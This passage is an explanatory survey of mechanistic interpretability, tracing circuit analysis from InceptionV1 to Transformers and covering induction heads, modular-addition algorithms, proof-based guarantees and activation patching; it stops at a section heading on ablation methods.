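# Reverse engineering Transformer language models with causal interventions, and how far it scales

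## From vision networks to Transformers

Reverse engineering a neural network means describing, step by step, the algorithm its parts use to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. Around 2020 it mainly studied networks that classify images. Most of the work has since moved to language models, which predict the next word of a text. Nearly all of these models use a design called the Transformer.

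A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that stay fixed after training. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them slightly a very large number of times to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the finished model can print every weight and record every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers are still not an explanation.

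Other ways of studying a model support weaker claims than reverse engineering does. Someone who has watched a model complete thousands of prompts may predict its next answer fairly well without knowing anything about its internals. Saliency methods score parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by how much they matter to the output. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that these methods give little or no insight into the mechanism that connects input to output. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to recover some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but later layers may not use it. A researcher who reverse engineers a model makes the stronger, causal claim that particular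 parts compute particular things and that these computations produce the output. Unlike a correlation, this claim implies what will happen when someone alters one of those parts, so an experiment can show it to be false.

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations to the machine's memory. A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight determines how one activation affects another, so it can be understood only when both activations have a meaning. To explain a network fully, researchers therefore need to divide its activations into pieces that make sense separately, identify what each piece represents, and describe the operations that lead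 from the input through those pieces to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most ambitious version of this goal as specifying the network's whole computation in something as explicit as pseudocode.

The analogy also gives a reason to study the weights. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by going through its inputs. The weights are a finite description of what the network does on every input. But there may be hundreds of billions of them, and Olah expected reverse engineering them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

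### Neurons and weights in InceptionV1

The first sustained attempt of this kind studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including around a hundred breeds of dog. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every location in the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) treated the single neuron as the basic unit and interpreted the weights between neurons. A neuron in this network adds up the activations of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Once researchers know what two connected neurons respond to, they can interpret a positive weight as the earlier neuron counting as evidence for the later one, and a negative weight as it counting against.

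They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In the simplest case, this is a single neuron.

Their best-studied example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. They get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a simple curve detector to a full one. When the two have the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron adds up the simple detector's responses along that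 arc. When the simple detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same arc are negative. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve that the later neuron detects.

The curve detectors feed neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Several layers later, a neuron responds to cars, and its weights are just as easy to interpret. Window detectors excite it from the top of its field of view and wheel detectors from the bottom. Together, these circuits outline how the network gets from edges to an object, but Olah and colleagues present them separately and do not trace one unbroken path from arc to wheel to car.

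A plausible explanation of a network's weights can still be wrong, and much of the essay is about how to test one. The researchers generated images that maximized a curve neuron's activation, collected the photographs that activated it most, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next in its family started. They also checked that later neurons used the curve detectors as expected if they did detect curves. The most demanding check was to set the weights by hand. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from the same year, Olah says that a small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, and that the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the natural ones. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) treats the full study of this circuit, which Cammarata and colleagues published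 in 2021, as representative of the whole approach, which is to sort the neurons into families, trace the connections, and rebuild the inferred algorithm from scratch.

The talk also reports an intervention in which the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. This test matters most for later work because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to it will change.

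The programme explained a good part of one network, InceptionV1, but not all of it. Olah counted about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons as ones the team understood quite well, with coverage near 80% in the early layers, and he said that no human being yet understood any non-trivial neural network. Even the curve circuit has a long tail of small weights to which nobody assigned a role. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also reports orientations that no single curve neuron covered, although the 2020 essay had described the family as covering every orientation. The paper fills several of those gaps with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

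The method failed on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider one at a time. The car circuit suggested how these neurons arise. After the network forms a clean car detector, it spreads the car signal in the next layer over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They hypothesized that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of n dimensions, which has room for only n directions at exact right angles, has room for exponentially many that are nearly at right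 angles. Later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

### One prompt through a Transformer

A Transformer language model has neurons too, but they are only part of it. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, should continue the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here there are five, one for each word. A table, the embedding, supplies a vector for each token, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling and the information about word order, one layer changes the vector h at a position as follows:

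new h = old h + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP block)

An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the position of "is", the head computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector from the stream at each position up to and including that one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector at every position, takes the average of the values according to the pattern, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". In symbols, with x for the stream and W for the learned matrices, the addition at position i is

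Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ, the weight that position i gives to position j, comes from the dot product of W_Q xᵢ and W_K xⱼ. If nearly all of the weight falls on "France", the head has in effect copied something from the position of "France" to the position of "is".

The prediction depends on such movement because the model computes the next token only from the final vector at the last position. Without attention, a model would have to guess what follows "is" from the word "is" alone. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a Transformer with no layers can at best reproduce how often one word follows another.

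The feed-forward block, or MLP, comes after the heads and works on each position separately. Each hidden unit of this block, called an MLP neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. A neuron at the position of "is" could in principle respond when the stream there holds both "capital" and "France", and add a vector that favours "Paris". After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

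This shows which routes the information can take, but not which ones GPT-2 small uses. That question is not settled for recalling capitals. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used the prompt as a test case because nobody had published a sparse circuit for this behaviour in GPT-2 small.

Even GPT-2 small has many possible routes. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The token input and the final logits bring the number of nodes to 158. Whatever a component adds to the residual stream remains available afterwards, so every node feeds every later one. A head in the second layer can draw on 14 sources: the embedding, the 12 heads of the first layer and the first MLP block. It can use each source for its query, key or value, so it has 42 possible incoming connections. A head in the last layer has 432. Khadka gives a total of roughly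 32,000 connections for the whole model, counting each MLP block, with its thousands of neurons, as one node.

The meaning of "circuit" changed with the architecture. In the vision work, the nodes were features and the edges were weights. In most work on Transformers, as Rai and colleagues observe, the nodes are the outputs of whole components such as heads. A circuit in this sense is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The claim is causal, so the subset should still produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off. However, a diagram of which heads matter does not fully specify an algorithm, and the content of each node needs a separate explanation.

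### What makes a Transformer harder to read

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, included Olah, who had come from the vision work. They concluded that the circuits approach needed a thorough rethinking for language models, and attention is the most visible reason. In InceptionV1, the weight between two neurons at a given distance is the same for every photograph, so a researcher can study it directly. The corresponding quantity in a Transformer, such as the weight that "is" gives to "France", is computed only when the model receives a prompt. Replacing "France" with another word may change the attention pattern, and therefore which positions information moves between. Only the rule for computing the pattern is fixed, and it multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input. However, the pattern is the only non-linear part of a head. Researchers can therefore study where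 a head takes information from separately from what it does with that information, which is purely linear for any given pattern.

Another difficulty is that the coordinates of the residual stream don't give researchers a starting point. In the vision network, they could start from individual neurons because each had a fair chance of meaning something. But if someone rotates the residual stream's vector space and adjusts every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, the model's outputs stay the same while every coordinate becomes a different mixture of the old ones. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

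Contrary to the rotation argument, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, also from Anthropic, reports that individual coordinates in trained models behave differently from random directions. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its steps for each coordinate separately. The finding corrects the theory but does little to help interpret a model, since a coordinate can be statistically unusual and still have no evident meaning.

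All of the model's layers also share the same stream. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Those neurons share the stream's dimensions to pass information to equally many neurons in the later layers. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons delete what earlier ones have written, apparently to free up room. A vector taken from the middle of the stream is therefore a sum of many unrelated messages, so they preferred to study the connections between components rather than the stream itself.

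Finally, many computations involve several positions and more than one head. Earlier heads may have added information about "capital" to the position of "France" before a head in a middle layer reads from it, so the token at a position is a poor guide to what the position contains. Heads can build on each other to find, for instance, the subject of the previous clause, which no single head could find from the raw tokens. The number of possible pairs of heads in sequence grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube, although a trained model may use only a few of them.

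For these reasons, Elhage and colleagues began with models that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They acknowledged that their methods could therefore explain at best a small portion of a large language model. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them. The researchers had also had little success in finding MLP neurons with a clear individual meaning.

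### What scaling could mean

People often ask whether the approach "scales", and they may mean different things. One is whether it works on larger models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, while GPT-3, its 2020 successor, has 96, and the number of connections between components grows much faster than the number of layers. That same year, Olah asked how to extend the analysis to very large models or to large numbers of models. He suggested grouping circuits into a hierarchy, or studying only the differences between one network and the next to avoid starting over each time.

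Another difficulty is the number of behaviours. Recalling capitals is one of many behaviours of GPT-2 small, and the usual procedure requires new prompts, a new measure of success and, as Khadka stresses, a new search for each behaviour. An explanation of one behaviour also does not always apply to closely related ones, since models sometimes use different procedures for variants of what looks to a person like the same task.

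Scaling can also refer to human labour. The claims about InceptionV1 rest on thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons. Programs can now do part of the corresponding work on Transformers, mainly the search for important connections, but Khadka states that his method automates only this search and does not determine what each component computes.

Finally, explanations differ in how complete they are. For the capital of France, a coarse explanation would name the heads that carry information to the last position. A fuller one would state what each head moves and under what conditions, what the MLP neurons do with that information, and why "Paris" gets a higher logit than "London". A method can improve in one of these respects but not the others. For example, a fast program might return a circuit for a model with 96 layers without describing any of the circuit's nodes.

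## Reading the algorithm from the weights of small Transformers

A Transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks does little besides multiply vectors by fixed matrices. Elhage and colleagues used this to rewrite such models in an equivalent form that would be very slow to run but is much easier to interpret. In the smallest models, a researcher can read some of the behaviour from the resulting matrices without running the model on any text.

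### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's four learned matrices act in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where the head attends by giving the score between positions i and j as xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. The value and output matrices combine into W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

Apart from positional information, the heads in a one-layer model read only token embeddings. Multiplying W_QK by the embedding matrix W_E on both sides therefore gives a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token. Multiplying W_OV by W_E on one side and by the unembedding matrix W_U on the other gives a second table, of how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues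 compared this kind of understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database. The algorithm is fully understood, but it is too large for anyone to hold in their head.

The tables can also explain odd mistakes. Suppose that "in" and "at" both attend to an earlier "keep", and that attending to "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model write "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the second table doesn't depend on the current word, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

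Most heads in these models mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. The researchers detected copying automatically by computing the eigenvalues of the second table. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

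### Writing the model as a sum of paths

Since every head adds its output to the stream, the whole one-layer model multiplies out into a sum. Let tⱼ be the vector that marks which token stands at position j. The logits at position i are then

W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the logits. It is the only term in a model with no layers, and it captures word pairs such as "Barack Obama". Each of the other terms is a path through one head, h. Researchers can study each path separately and add up the results.

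In a model with two layers of 12 heads, a path can skip each layer or pass through one of its heads. This gives 13 × 13 = 169 paths, of which one is direct, 24 use a single head and 144 use two. To test whether the two-head paths mattered, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns and held them fixed in further runs. In the first run, they kept every head's output out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the second, they added the outputs that the heads had produced in the first, so information could pass through one head but not two. Allowing the two-head paths as well improved the predictions only slightly.

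That shortcut is harder to justify in deeper models. An attention-only model with the 12 layers and 12 heads per layer of GPT-2 small would have 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths. Many may contribute almost nothing, but there are too many to inspect one by one. The sum over paths also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why a head attends where it does.

### Induction heads

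That omission matters for the most important algorithm that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A has just occurred again. An induction head raises the logit of B, with the help of a head in the first layer:

1. The first-layer head attends from every position to the one before it. At the position of B, it adds to the stream the information that the preceding token was A.
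2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes a key at every position. Its key at B depends on what the first head added there, so this key represents A.
3. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token. The query matches the key at B, so most of the attention falls on B.
4. The head's output-value matrix copies the attended token, which raises the logit of B.

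Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head alters the keys of another. A head can also alter another's queries or values, but only altering the values produces the two-head paths in the sum above. The induction head depends entirely on the first-layer head to find the right position, yet someone who looked only at those paths would conclude that the heads hardly interact.

The algorithm works whatever A and B are, so it should also work on random tokens. The researchers tested this with a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. The weights were also consistent with the theory, since the matrices for matching and copying both had strongly positive eigenvalues. A later correction reported that a software bug had hidden some of the composition. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head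 that attends to the last several tokens, so the four steps describe the minimal form of the mechanism.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices of two-layer induction heads. For a simplified task and a modified architecture, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

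### The weaker case in large models

Induction heads attracted attention because they might explain in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in Transformers of any size. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss, or prediction error, at the 500th token of a text with that at the 50th. Analysing weights is much more complicated in large models with MLP blocks, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head that meets this definition in a large model may not work by the four steps above.

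Researchers followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, loss on the 500th token was at first less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th. This gap grew to about 0.4 nats in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The models' new mistakes also fit this mechanism. For example, one model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a *Harry Potter* passage where "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice.

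Two experiments went beyond correlation. In one, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which removes the need for a helper head in the first layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had barely done before, and deeper models developed it earlier. The other experiment used ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or its value on an unrelated input. Ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning from small attention-only models.

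"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models, and it rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational. The large models had only about 15 training snapshots, so two changes could easily appear to coincide. When induction heads form, models may also be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce these heads and other mechanisms together.

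Later ablations fill part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on predicting synthetic token sequences. With all induction heads set to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This is causal evidence from real language models, but the task relies heavily on repeated patterns, and the 3-billion-parameter result suggests that something besides induction heads also contributes.

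### Modular addition, almost in full

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tried to explain everything a network does, including its MLP block, rather than a single mechanism like the induction head. They trained a one-layer Transformer with four heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, and the network saw 30% of them in training.

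The algorithm places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. The attention heads and MLP neurons then combine these according to the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding 113 to a number turns it through a whole number of circles, so the remainder takes care of itself. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute

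cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The network doesn't need to multiply activations again for this step, because the weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) as constants. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. But with a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 99.8% as high as the right one. The network adds up cosines at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak together only at the right answer.

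Nanda and colleagues found each part of this algorithm in the trained network. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the MLP activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

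A good fit might still miss what matters to the output, so they also intervened:

- Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply.
- Removing every other frequency lowered the loss by 70%, so what the explanation left out was slightly harmful noise.
- Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output made the network worse than one that guesses at random.

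The explanation also clarified how the network learned. It memorised its training examples early on, but its accuracy on new ones jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues showed that the circuit had formed gradually before the jump, which came while training was removing the memorised solution.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output contains the required products, but not how neurons that only add and set negative values to zero produce them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes this step in related networks as numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral, and supports the account with a formal proof.

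The choice of task made this analysis much easier, because mathematicians already knew the identities and the researchers could check every input. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, because not all of them have a known algorithm of this kind. The result also does not show that large language models do arithmetic in the same way.

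### A different algorithm for the same task

Even for modular addition, similar networks don't always learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer Transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal attention and learned roughly the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it could only average the two inputs before the MLP, and it learned a method they call the Pizza.

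Both networks arrange the numbers in circles. The Pizza network takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle. The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. From this, the MLP can find the answer with an operation like taking an absolute value, which is easy for its neurons, whereas the Clock must multiply its inputs. The two methods give different logits for a candidate c:

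Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor should make all the logits small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular values of a − b. With three circles, which fail at different values, its accuracy was 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits on each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

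So the circles in the embedding, the most striking pattern in these weights, do not reveal which algorithm a network uses. To tell the two algorithms apart, the researchers had to derive a prediction that differed between them. When they varied the width of the network and the strength of attention, networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and some used neither.

Later work looks for what the variants share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind circuits that had seemed different. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies why training produces sine and cosine features, and attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. If the proposed abstraction holds, the abstract explanation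 could carry over from one network to another, but researchers would still need to check the details in each network.

### From explanations to proofs

Ablations test an explanation on selected inputs and with selected replacements, whereas a proof would cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive accuracy guarantees from explanations. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head models without MLP blocks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to.

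The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. A shorter proof uses the model's structure. If the model is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence, so the proof only has to check those simpler sequences. Even shorter proofs rely on the finding that attention increases with the size of the number. They treat many small numbers alike and assume the worst case for the differences between them.

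| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention rule | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement based on which parts barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Shortening the proof weakens the guarantee, even though the models are just as accurate. The last two rows show that using more knowledge of the model can recover some of this loss with a proof of about the same length. Across the 151 models, the guarantee was also tighter where the simplified attention rule was closer to the real weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

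The main obstacle is the unexplained part of a model. An ablation typically replaces this part with a value such as zero or an average, but a proof has to assume the values that would do the most damage. In these models, a one-dimensional approximation captures the attention rule almost perfectly. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the rule separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. In the real model, the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but the researchers could show this only by multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

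More layers make this worse. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a bound on the difference between a model and an approximation of it built block by block:

total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last

Here εᵢ is the error introduced at block i, and each L is the largest factor by which a later block can magnify a difference in its input. If every block could double a difference, the formula would multiply an error in the first of 12 blocks by 2,048. *BlockCert* applies the formula to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, but uses measured errors and assumes limits on magnification that nobody has proved for all inputs. The result is therefore conditional and does not guarantee how the model behaves on every text.

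Gross and colleagues wrote their proof strategies by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, this method gave meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves exact, computer-checked statements about what one-layer attention-only Transformers can compute, but does not extend them to trained models at scale. As of October 2026, these follow-ups have automated parts of the work but have not solved the problem of accumulating errors.

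### What breaks in a full-sized model

MLP blocks stop the path expansion because their neurons are non-linear. A neuron's response to two inputs together is not the sum of its responses to each, so one path can't be followed through it separately from the others. The expansion still describes what reaches the neurons of a first-layer MLP and how the neurons of the last layer affect the logits. For the computation in between, Elhage and colleagues saw no alternative to interpreting the neurons themselves, as in the vision work. Nanda and colleagues could interpret the neurons of one block because nearly all of them followed a formula they already had.

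Normalisation causes less trouble, but most of these studies leave it out. Before each block reads from the stream, a standard Transformer subtracts the vector's average, divides by a measure of its spread, and rescales it with learned weights. Researchers can absorb everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and therefore on the input, so it changes the size of every path through that point. Paths that cross different layers are no longer directly comparable.

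The count of 13¹² paths assumes fixed attention patterns, but the patterns also become more complicated with depth. A head in the twelfth layer computes each score from a query vector and a key vector. Each vector is a sum over 13¹¹ paths, so the score has 13²², or about 3 × 10²⁴, terms even if all earlier patterns are held fixed. Olsson and colleagues concluded that working out the exact circuits mathematically becomes much harder with many layers and MLP blocks, and instead observed larger models in training, altered them and measured what changed.

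## Replacing activations to trace a computation

Activation patching is the most common way to intervene in a larger model. A researcher replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run, then measures the change in output. The researcher can patch a component without knowing what it does.

### One patch, step by step

GPT-2 small should continue the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". To find the parts of the model that favour John over Mary, a researcher chooses:

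- a clean prompt, here the sentence above
- a corrupted prompt that changes the answer, such as the same sentence with John as the giver, which the model should complete with "Mary"
- a component, such as the output of one attention head
- an output metric, here the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one

The metric stays fixed across runs, so in this example it is always the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary".

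Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the component's activation. The second run uses the corrupted prompt and provides a baseline. The third uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the component's activation with the saved one. The normalised effect of the patch is

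(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The effect is (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the logit difference lost to corruption. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative value means the clean activation moved the output further from the right answer.

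Researchers usually repeat this for every head or layer and plot the results. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of components, so for very large models *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a faster, gradient-based approximation.

The logit difference makes the results easier to interpret. Many parts of GPT-2 small help it recognise that the text is English or that the next word should be a name. If these parts raise the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally, their effects cancel out in the difference. Zhang and Nanda also prefer this metric to the probability of the right answer, because probability can miss components that make that answer less likely.

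The choice of corrupted prompt matters even more, since patching can only detect components that carry something in which the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how different corruptions of such a sentence isolate different information. Applied to the example, three of the options are:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
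|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Mary | Which name is the answer, and where it first appears |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Which name is the answer, but not where it first appears |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and the fact that one of them repeats |

A head that only registers the position of the answer would seem important with the first corruption but not the second. A head that detects repeated names in general might seem important only with the third.

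### The origin in mediation analysis

Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In its standard example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them affects the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 like the aspirin, as intermediate steps between the prompt and the prediction. Other researchers had already forced individual neurons on or off, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit this work with making causal methods popular in interpretability.

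Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to its value for "man", a method called activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

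A researcher can run a model on the same prompt with and without an intervention, whereas a medical trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. On sentences about two people with different occupations, changing the attention of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all 144, which suggested that a behaviour might depend on few components.

### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

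Patching can go in either direction. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, warn that the two methods often give different results.

Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when two earlier components, A and B, both work correctly. Restoring only one of them has no effect because the other is still corrupted. But breaking either one ruins the answer, so noising finds both. If instead either A or B is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, while breaking only one has no effect because the other is intact. Denoising then finds both and noising finds neither. Transformers contain both arrangements. One head may need another's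 output, and some models have backup heads that take over when a main head fails.

Restoring an activation can also recover the right output without revealing every component the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize" even if the head and both words are still corrupted, because that activation was computed when they were clean. Restoring the neuron is sufficient here, although the model could not have computed its clean activation without the head.

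### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

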